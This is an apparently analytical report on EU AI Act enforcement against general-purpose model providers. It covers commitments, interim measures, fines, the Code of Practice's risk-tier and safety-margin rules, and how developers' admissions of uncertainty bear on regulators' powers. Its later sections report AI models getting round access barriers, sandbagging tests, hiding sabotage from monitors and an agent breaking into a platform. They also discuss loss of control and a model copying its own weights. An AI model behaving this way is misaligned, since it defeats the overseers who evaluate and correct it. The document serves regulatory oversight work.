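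In the new rules for AI systems, Article 75c expressly allows fines and daily penalties for breaking a commitment. A provider accused of breaking a commitment about a model could argue that lawmakers knew how to write such a sanction and did not write one for models. The Commission could reply that the word "binding" would have no effect if breaking a commitment carried no sanction. That is a fair reply, but courts are usually reluctant to infer a fine that the law does not state.

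A more reliable response is for the Commission to return to the original problem. If it had opened formal proceedings and then closed them, Article 6 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets it reopen them if the provider does not respect its commitments, if the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. If it accepted the commitments before opening proceedings, it can open them for the first time. The provider would then face the possible fine it had hoped to avoid. It would also lose some goodwill, because the Commission must take commitments into account when it sets the amount.

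The Commission can reopen a case if there is a "significant change to the systemic risks". If researchers find a dangerous ability that the model had all along, estimates of the risk will change even though the model has not, and the provider might argue that this does not qualify. The Commission would not need to win that argument, because the regulation introduces its list of grounds with "including", so the list is not complete. Under *Article 75b*, which governs commitments for AI systems, the AI Office needs one of three grounds to reopen a case: a material change in the facts on which it based its decision, a broken commitment, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

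### Interim measures

The same implementing regulation contains a faster power for emergencies. Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order interim measures by decision, including measures that keep a model off the market, if:

- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers;
- there appears, at first sight, to be an infringement of the Act;
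- the Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings.

When the draft appeared in March 2026, PPC Land (2026) noted that this would let the Commission pull a model before any formal finding that the provider had broken the law.

The trigger for an interim measure differs from those in Article 93. If a developer has followed every rule but the AI Office's tests reveal a serious danger, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93, and probably withdrawal too, but it cannot order an interim measure, because there is no infringement. If a developer has released a model with hardly any risk assessment and the model is already helping criminals, the Commission can order an interim measure, because a breach of Article 55 can justify one. It cannot yet request mitigation under point (b), because the AI Office has not tested the model. A developer that is merely unsure about its model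 therefore risks an interim measure only if being unsure, or the way it handled its doubts, looks like a breach.

The third condition is odd because, read literally, it means the Commission loses this power as soon as it opens proceedings over the same conduct. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does the opposite and allows interim measures in the context of proceedings. The difference could soon matter in practice. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Bloomberg has reported that the AI Office may open its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, in December 2026. The Commission might argue that "before" means "even before". Even if that argument failed, it could still use Article 93 after opening proceedings.

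Article 5(3) also sets no limit on how long an interim measure may last and does not require the Commission to hear the provider first. A provider would object to both omissions.

#### Was the Commission allowed to create this power?

A more basic objection is that the Act's own rules on supervising general-purpose models do not provide for interim measures. An implementing regulation, which the Commission adopts to carry out a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, may fill in details of that law but may not add to it.

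The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act. Under Article 92(6), the Commission is to set out how evaluations work. Under Article 101(6), it is to set out "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An interim order to keep a product off the market has little to do with arranging an evaluation. It does not safeguard the provider either, and it is hard to describe as part of the proceedings because it comes before they open. The regulation's preamble explains the rules on access, hearings, confidential files and time limits, but does not mention interim measures.

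The omission looks worse beside the Digital Services Act and the main regulation on competition procedure, which both contain the Commission's power to order interim measures in the law itself. Lawmakers took a similar approach to AI systems, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. They put the AI Office's powers to inspect, find non-compliance and impose penalties in the Act, and left matters such as limitation periods and access to the file to implementing acts. They added that the office may not avoid the limits on a specific power by relying on a related general one. That rule concerns AI systems, but a provider could ask a court to apply the same principle to models.

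The Commission's best defence is that point (c) of Article 93 already allows it to have a model withdrawn whenever this is necessary and appropriate. Article 5(3) would then give it no new power and only set stricter conditions for urgent cases, which providers would have little reason to complain about. This defence depends on reading point (c) literally. If withdrawal requires an evaluation first, Article 5(3) lets the Commission do something that the Act does not. Even on the literal reading, it is awkward that Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures while Article 5(3) lets it "order" them, and that the regulation does not cite Article 93 as a basis.

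Governments cannot give the interim measures a legal basis by failing to object, though the Commission can also point out that it acted openly. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) described the measures in March, when the draft was open for comment, and a committee of member states later approved the regulation.

A provider would have a good chance of defeating an order that rested on Article 5(3) alone. It is also doubtful that the Commission could fine a provider for disobeying the order, because Article 101 does not mention fines for disobeying an interim measure. In an emergency, the Commission would do better to request restriction or withdrawal under Article 93, set a very short deadline, and explain the urgency in its reasons. It could cite Article 5(3) as additional support.

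### Fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information or documents, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine in all four cases is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or refuse access, probably because Article 99(5) sets those amounts for false information about AI systems. Under the Act, a provider can be fined as much for hiding an infringement as for the infringement itself, and one that does both could face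 two grounds for a fine. With the lower maximum, a provider with a serious infringement to hide could save money by refusing to answer.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025. For a fine in 2026, the ceiling would be:

3% × $400 billion = $12 billion

Christoph's more cautious estimate is that the figure would exceed €9 billion. The fixed and turnover-based ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and for companies below that the maximum fine stays at €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could therefore be fined half its annual revenue.

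Using Alphabet's turnover assumes that the Commission can count the whole group. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the *provider*, which a large group might argue means only the subsidiary that supplies the model. The Commission would probably count the whole group, because EU competition law generally treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking.

These fines are maximums. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice, which may lower fines for signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission can fine negligent infringements as well as intentional ones, but a provider that was careful and still got something wrong can avoid a fine.

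The procedure has four steps:

1. *Opening.* The Commission may open formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It does not need to do so before it demands information, tests a model or requests measures under Article 93.
2. *Preliminary findings.* The Commission tells the provider what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider can now ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the other documents without redactions, but internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel stay closed.
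3. *Reply.* The provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The draft that CMS described would have allowed a minimum of only 14 days.
4. *Decision.* The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, the complainant can comment before the Commission closes it.

The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The rules set no deadlines for the Commission to move from one step to the next, so a case could easily take years. This makes fines a poor tool for dealing with a model that may be dangerous now, especially since the Commission must use Article 93, not Article 101, to order the provider to change anything.

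### The route through AI systems

The Commission may also be able to act against the product through which people use the model. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT is a typical example, because OpenAI makes both the app and its models. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including AI in certain regulated products and some systems used by police forces and financial institutions. The office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines.

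For these systems the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which normally checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. Some of these powers go beyond those it has over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. The office can order corrective measures and can restrict, withdraw or recall a system, after notifying the national authority for the market concerned. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, a company that refused to obey would owe more than 3% of its annual turnover after 219 days. A provider that refuses to withdraw a model faces no comparable accumulating penalty.

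The evidence the AI Office collects could be as useful as the penalties. Article 75a allows the office to use it "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. Documents from an inspection of a chatbot could therefore apparently support a case about the model behind it. But an inspection that was really about the model would be open to challenge, because the office needs a genuine reason to inspect the system.

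This route has two serious limits. First, withdrawing a chatbot does not withdraw the model, which other companies could go on using through an API. Second, the system has to break a rule that applies to it, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that most AI agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. For now, the rules most likely to matter are the transparency duties and the list of prohibited practices. The Omnibus added systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent to that list, so the route could work well against an image generator of that kind. It would be much less useful against a chatbot whose developer cannot tell whether the model might escape human control.

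The table sets out the Commission's options, using "standard fine" for a fine under Article 101.

| Measure | Trigger | Sanction for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate to secure compliance; does not cover Article 55 | Standard fine |
| Request to mitigate a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern; no infringement needed | Standard fine |
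| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Necessary and appropriate; it is disputed whether an infringement or an evaluation must come first | Standard fine |
| Binding commitments | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigations during a structured dialogue | No express fine; the Commission can open or reopen the case |
| Interim measure | Urgency, risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, before proceedings open; doubtful legal basis | No express fine |
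| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI system built by the model's own provider | The system breaks the rules for AI systems | Fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover |

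## What does the Code of Practice require when a developer is unsure that a model is safe?

The Commission can have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn, but under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice the developer is supposed to do so first. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter promises to go ahead with a model only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must leave a margin for what it does not know and explain to the AI Office why it went ahead, but it does not have to prove that the model is safe. The main weakness is that each company largely decides for itself what counts as acceptable.

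### Legal status

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice that turn the Act's general duties into specific steps. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice over nine months, with feedback from providers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. On 1 August 2025 the Commission found that the Code met the requirements of Article 56, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The AI Board also confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

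However, the opening objectives of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) state that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could accept that a signatory followed every measure and still find that it infringed the Act. Under Article 55, only a formal European standard would create a presumption that a developer complies. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that signing the Code creates a "presumption of compliance".

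Breaking the Code does not automatically infringe the Act, and the fines in Article 101 are for infringing the Act, not the Code. A signatory that breaks a commitment loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of Article 55. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission, but the Act still applies to them.

### Who signed, and what happens to those that did not

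The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent company to refuse. It announced its decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, according to Corinne Khayat of the law firm UGGC Avocats. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

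The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code. The AI Office also promised that, at the start, it would assume good faith from signatories that had not yet put every measure into practice and help them catch up.

Companies that do not sign the Code must report their own measures to the office and explain how these meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the office will know less about how they work. The Commission will therefore probably judge Meta against the Code too, even though Meta rejected it. Meta can argue that a different method works just as well, but it must do so in detail.

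### Finding and analysing the risks

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess risks, reduce them and decide whether they are acceptable. In it, the company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level of risk that any of them has reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The company must adopt the Framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The office should therefore have the Framework about a week before release, if not earlier.

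The company then carries out a full assessment of each model, at least before placing it on the market. It has to identify the risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Every signatory must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and goals that differ from what people intended. A developer must consider this risk even if the evidence for it is thin. An appendix also lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic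 risk, so a developer that does not understand why its model acts as it does must treat that lack of understanding as relevant to the assessment.

In recital (g) of the chapter, signatories also recognise that the precautionary principle has an important role where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The only stated consequence is that developers should take into account where current trends in research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. The recital does not require them to hold back a model whenever the data are incomplete. But recital (i) requires them to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Together, the two recitals give the AI Office a reasonable argument for caution wherever the chapter uses an open-ended word such as "appropriate".

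For each risk, the Code requires the developer to gather general evidence, test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release. The developer must normally use at least state-of-the-art methods. It may use simpler ones only if they can "conclusively" rule out the risk, so a developer that is still unsure cannot rely on them.

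One important source of doubt is that a model may do badly on a test because nobody prompted it well, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use testing techniques that minimise both problems. Their testers need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too. If a signatory searches early and finds none, it may continue without them, but it must count their absence as additional uncertainty.

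The final estimate can be a word such as "moderate" if the evidence doesn't support a number. This is realistic, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating the probability that people lose control of a model. However, a company could use "moderate" for a risk it understands quite well or one it hardly understands, so the AI Office needs to read the reasons behind the estimate.

A developer does not need outside testing if its new model is no more capable than an older "safe reference model" and the developer knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Here too, the developer has to leave a wide enough margin for errors and missing information. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its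 status as safe, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment that were skipped.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

For each risk, the developer defines tiers, or levels of danger. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and to refer to the model's capabilities. They may also refer to its tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the developer may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four on the mandatory list. Loss of control is on that list, so developers must define measurable tiers for it, even though it may depend less on a model's capabilities than on how it tends to behave when unobserved.

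The company must then explain how it uses the tiers, and why using them *ensures* that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. In applying them, it has to add a safety margin that takes into account uncertainty about:

- the model, which may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment, which may have underestimated what the model can do;
- the safeguards, which someone may get around or switch off. The model itself might do so too.

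The chapter gives no formula for the margin. Suppose that a developer has written a set of tasks in which the model tries to act without human monitors noticing, and that the tier begins at a success rate of 50%. The new model succeeds in 35% of the tasks. With earlier models, better prompting later raised the first results by about 10 percentage points, and the developer expects tools that it will add after release to contribute another 8:

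35 + 10 + 8 = 53

Under this simple method, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier, even though no test has shown that it has. The developer would then need to apply the safeguards its Framework sets out for that tier.

A margin like this works when past experience gives the developer some idea of how wrong its estimate might be. It works much less well if the developer suspects that the model is sandbagging, because the true figure could be 36% or 90%. The chapter still requires an "appropriate" margin in that case, but gives no method for setting one. The developer could limit the model's access to tools, or assume that the model has already reached the tier and apply the stronger safeguards. If the developer can do neither, it may be unable to reach a conclusion.

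### Proceeding or not proceeding

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop a model, use it or place it on the market only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the signatory has not determined that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment before it proceeds.

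The measure covers risks that are "not determined to be acceptable", which is a broader category than risks the company has found to be unacceptable. If a company has tested its model for months and still cannot reach a conclusion, it has not determined that the risks are acceptable, so the Code does not allow it to go ahead.

A developer that has doubts about its model can still release it if it determines that the risks are acceptable. For example, a company might write that it cannot rule out that its model could deceive its monitors, but that limited access and a second monitoring system keep the risk acceptable even if it can. That company may be wrong, but it has made the determination that the Code requires. If a company with a similar model wrote that it could not work out whether the risks were acceptable, it would not have made that determination and would break its promise by releasing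 the model. Companies therefore have an incentive to declare the risks acceptable, so the AI Office has to examine whether the safeguards would work if the model were deceptive.

Who makes the decision also matters, because a head of product may find ambiguous results more reassuring than a head of safety would. In one arrangement described in Measure 8.1, those who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates, a different senior executive monitors how well they do it, and a board committee oversees both. A signatory that follows this division and arranges suitable internal audits has presumably fulfilled the measure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies this as the part of the chapter's governance rules that most needs clarifying and provides a detailed checklist. But the measure does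 not give the monitoring executive a veto over release.

### What the Model Report must contain

The company sets out the results in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires it to include:

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
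- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The second item is probably the most useful for supervision. A developer might write that its justification for releasing the model depends on being able to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. If that reasoning later becomes unreadable, the justification no longer holds under the conditions the developer set in advance, and Measure 7.6 requires the developer to reassess the risks and update the report.

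The AI Office can check the justification against other parts of the report. The company must provide all relevant test results, at least five random samples of what the model did in each evaluation, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and a description of the safeguards' limitations. It must also report developments that change the general risk landscape, and the chapter gives a less readable chain of thought as one example.

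According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want, as the main safeguard. A Model Report for such a release would have to explain why alignment is enough when the developer can monitor the model's reasoning less reliably. This could be difficult, because researchers monitor that reasoning partly to check whether the model is aligned.

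The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, but the office does not approve the report before release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, but it must send the justification at once. It may black out parts of the report only where national security law requires this. For its most capable models, the company normally has to send an updated report every six months. Companies that sign the code publish only summaries, without sensitive commercial information, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

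### Reporting incidents before the cause is clear

If something goes wrong after release, a signatory cannot wait until it understands what happened. Measure 9.3 sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
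| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another place | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The first report has to describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under recital (j), reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

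In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The five-day deadline would presumably apply to such a breach, even if the developer did not yet know why the agent had done it. Near misses, in which serious harm could have occurred but did not, have no deadline of their own. But a near miss can require a company to update its Model Report, even if it involved another company's similar model.

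### Do developers mark their own homework?

The most common criticism of the Code is that companies set the criteria their own models must meet, including the risk tiers, the size of the safety margin and the level of risk they accept. Martino Lena argues that many of these choices look technical but are judgements about values. For example, in some tests of what Astra could do, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have completed the tasks it refused. This errs on the side of overestimating the model's abilities. Martino Lena considers it defensible, but nothing required OpenAI to present it as a choice about which mistake would be worse.

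Martino Lena also claims that a provider can meet the Code's requirements "while disclosing little". This seems too pessimistic about what the AI Office sees, since the Model Report includes unredacted test results and justifications. The criticism is stronger when applied to the provider's standard for judging those results, because even a very detailed report may show only that a model meets criteria that were too lenient.

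The companies got this freedom partly because they asked for it, but also because the science was unsettled. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking capabilities to those levels, or choosing the right safeguards. If the experts who drafted the Code had fixed a threshold for loss of control in July 2025, they would have had little evidence for it, and it would probably be out of date by now.

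### How company frameworks treat loss of control

Outside assessments suggest that companies have not used this freedom very well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Both have signed the Code. Many elements of the frameworks were missing or too vague. Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also cover risk management in general, not loss of control in particular.

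The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) graded eight companies and concluded that none had a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In the category of existential safety, which covers risks to humanity as a whole, three companies received a D and five an F. Four of the eight (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) have signed the Safety and Security chapter, so at least one signatory received an F. Some companies did much better in the category for safety frameworks, where the top grade was C+, so a company can evidently have a reasonably good document about managing risk without a convincing plan for keeping control of its models.

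The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), was hardly more favourable. Its panel judged efforts such as Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control to be "entirely inadequate", and gave no company more than a C- in that area. The panel also questioned the industry's reliance on reading a model's internal workings or its chain of thought, because "detection is not prevention". This is a fair objection to a safety case that consists only of monitoring, but a monitor can prevent harm if someone is ready to stop the model quickly when the monitor raises an alarm.

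In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined, among other problems, whether anyone could do so in time. Using public material, they reconstructed how a typical frontier company might let an AI agent work on its own code, then applied three methods that safety engineers use to find weaknesses in complex systems. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention could make an otherwise sound control useless, and that everyday variations in work could gradually weaken the safeguards. Outsiders often could not verify from the published frameworks who was responsible for what, or whether warnings reached the right people.

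These results point to a gap in how the Code treats loss of control. Its tiers must be defined by the model's capabilities, but in this scenario the company loses control partly because its staff react too slowly, so the same model could be fairly safe in one company and dangerous in another. A careful developer can account for this in its safety margin, which must cover the ways safeguards might fail, but a developer that only tests the model could miss it.

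All these assessments rely at least partly on what companies publish. The AI Office receives the unredacted Frameworks, which may be more detailed, so the published versions may not reflect everything the office knows.

### Can the AI Office reject a framework?

The AI Office can act against a Framework it considers inadequate, although the chapter has no procedure for approving or rejecting Frameworks and a signatory does not have to wait for the office's consent. The office can conclude that a Framework does not meet the Code's requirements and tell the company that it will no longer accept the Framework as evidence of compliance. If the company does nothing, the Commission can investigate a breach of Article 55 and eventually impose a fine.

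The Code's text gives the AI Office a good basis for rejecting a Framework that is plainly too weak. Suppose a company sets its first tier for loss of control at the point where a model can take over a data centre and keep humans from shutting it down. This tier is measurable, it refers to capabilities, and no model has reached it. But the company must also show that staying below the tier keeps the risk acceptable. It could not show this, because a much less capable model could already do serious damage. The company also cannot substitute its own idea of what is "appropriate", because the Code defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

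The Code also requires Frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which means going beyond "best practice" to the forefront of research and governance. It defines best practice as what providers generally accept, so the AI Office does not have to accept that a Framework is good enough just because it is similar to everyone else's. If one company finds a better way to measure loss of control, the office can ask the others why they are not using it.

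The reply is much weaker when a Framework is only somewhat too optimistic. In the example above, the developer set its tier at a 50% success rate. The AI Office might think 30% would be safer, but it would have trouble proving that 50% is wrong because there is no established method for choosing the figure. It also cannot simply substitute its own figure, since the Commission would need a worrying evaluation of the model before it could request specific mitigations.

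A company can also change its criteria. The developer whose model came out at 53% could raise the threshold to 60% shortly before release. The chapter does not forbid this, but it requires a changelog explaining how and why the Framework changed, and the office receives the new version within five business days. Such a convenient change would be hard to explain, though less so if the company published new research at the same time. The office would then have to judge the quality of that research.

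Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make such judgements, and require them to explain each one. The office could then see, for example, that only one company leaves no margin for sandbagging. Comparing companies would make an unusually lenient threshold easier to spot, though it would not show which threshold is right. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and could include the idea in the next version, but the requirement would bind only companies that chose to sign the new text.

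Until then, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough people to question what companies send it. When the Code appeared, the experts who chaired work on its safety chapter recommended a safety unit of 100 people. A year later, a Commission official told Soares that the office's AI safety team had 38. A team of that size can probably spot an obvious gap in a Framework, but it will find it harder to argue with a well-staffed company about whether a threshold should be 30% or 50%.

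## Could a developer's admission of uncertainty legally trigger these powers?

If a developer admits that it cannot be sure its model is safe, the Commission can treat that as a reason to demand information and to test the model. It cannot require specific mitigations based on the admission alone. Whether the admission could also prove a breach of the Act depends on what the developer admitted and whether it still kept the model on the market. No EU court has interpreted these provisions yet, and the text is ambiguous on several points.

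### Three kinds of admission

The broadest admissions are general warnings by executives or employees. When OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its chief scientist warned about "unchecked alien intelligence", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Such a warning doesn't identify a test result, a missing safeguard or how the model could cause harm. It may also be the speaker's personal view of where AI is heading, which the company might not share.

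Published safety documents state more specific limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether Astra would break rules to finish a task. In one, OpenAI set very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target in the test infrastructure. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI still cautioned that finding no failures in such tests "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings".

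The card also reports failures, which would be more useful to the Commission than the caveat. When Astra met a barrier such as an access-denied error, it looked for a way round it in 19% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it adds in normal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing and could sometimes hide sabotage from them.

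In its system card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing "our increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low. The rating alone gives a regulator little information, but the Commission could ask which incidents changed the company's view and why it raised the rating by only one step.

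The most serious admission would be a statement in a Model Report that the developer cannot show a risk to be acceptable. Model Reports are largely confidential, so this example is invented:

> Our tests found no attempts at sabotage. However, the model often recognises our tests, and we do not know how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. We cannot show that the risk of loss of control is acceptable.

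A company is unlikely to admit such uncertainty on the day of release, because the Code of Practice would then forbid the release. The admission is more likely to appear in a later update, when the model may already have millions of users. For example, outside researchers might show that a model can get past the monitoring system its developer used to justify the release. The developer would then have to reassess the model and, under the European Commission's text of the Code, give the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of approving it.

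### What an admission is enough for

#### Information and testing

The Commission can request information without any admission, so an admission mainly helps it ask better questions. It could ask what evidence lay behind the chief scientist's warning, but OpenAI might truthfully answer that the warning was an opinion about the future. After the system card, the Commission could ask for the records of the runs in which Astra looked for a way round a barrier. After the invented Model Report, it could ask why the model is still on sale.

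The threshold for an evaluation is almost as low. Article 92, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office "investigate systemic risks", and not knowing the size of a risk is a natural reason to investigate it. However, a request for access to the model must state reasons. A general warning is a weak reason for choosing one company's model, because it usually applies equally to competitors' models. The caveat in the Astra system card is a much better reason, since it identifies a question that OpenAI's own tests left open.

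An admission might also open the other route to an evaluation, which is available when the information the Commission has requested is insufficient to assess compliance. If a developer answers a formal request with "we do not know", the Commission could treat that answer as insufficient. The developer might object that its answer was complete and that only the underlying knowledge is missing. Even if the objection succeeded, the AI Office could still test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk.

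#### Qualified alerts

OpenAI's findings about monitoring probably supply the "concrete identifiable risk" that the Scientific Panel needs for a qualified alert, because they identify the model, the behaviour and a way it could lead to harm: Astra might sabotage someone's work without the monitors detecting it. A general warning does not supply such a risk, and neither does the caveat that tests cannot cover every setting, which is true of every model. OpenAI obtained its findings by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so, not that it tends to. That should still be enough for a suspicion. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, alerts are meant to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which suggests that the Panel can issue one before anyone has established how large the risk is.

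The Panel may never see the most serious admissions, because under the Code companies give their Model Reports to the AI Office, and the Code does not entitle the Panel to a copy. The office can open an evaluation without an alert from the Panel, which makes this gap less important. Alerts will matter more when an admission is public and the office has not reacted to it.

#### A breach of Article 55

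An executive's general warning about the future of AI is not evidence of a breach, because it does not show that the company assessed its own model poorly.

A limitation disclosed in a system card will often count in the developer's favour, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and an evaluator who cannot explain a test's limits has not fully understood the result. The disclosure becomes evidence against the developer if it shows that the company omitted a test that other frontier developers run, or found a danger and did nothing about it.

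The invented Model Report is a harder case. A signatory that keeps its model on the market after writing such a statement has broken its promise under the Code to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But the Code is not the law, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that its safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The developer could use this to argue that Article 55 alone requires less, and that it complied with that article by assessing the risk properly and adding the best safeguards available.

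The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which requires a provider that does not adhere to an approved code or follow a European standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A signatory that ignores the Code's central rule on release arguably no longer adheres to it on that point, so it would have to show that its alternative was adequate. That will be difficult for a company that has just written that it cannot show the risk is acceptable. A company that never signed the Code, such as Meta, would be in the same position if it made a similar admission.

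This argument is probably right, though it has a gap. The Commission must still prove an infringement before it imposes a fine, even though providers have a duty to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 also requires providers to *mitigate* risks, not to eliminate them or prove that little risk remains. A developer that limited its model to a few customers while it investigated might well have done enough, whatever it wrote about its doubts, but one that changed nothing probably would not have.

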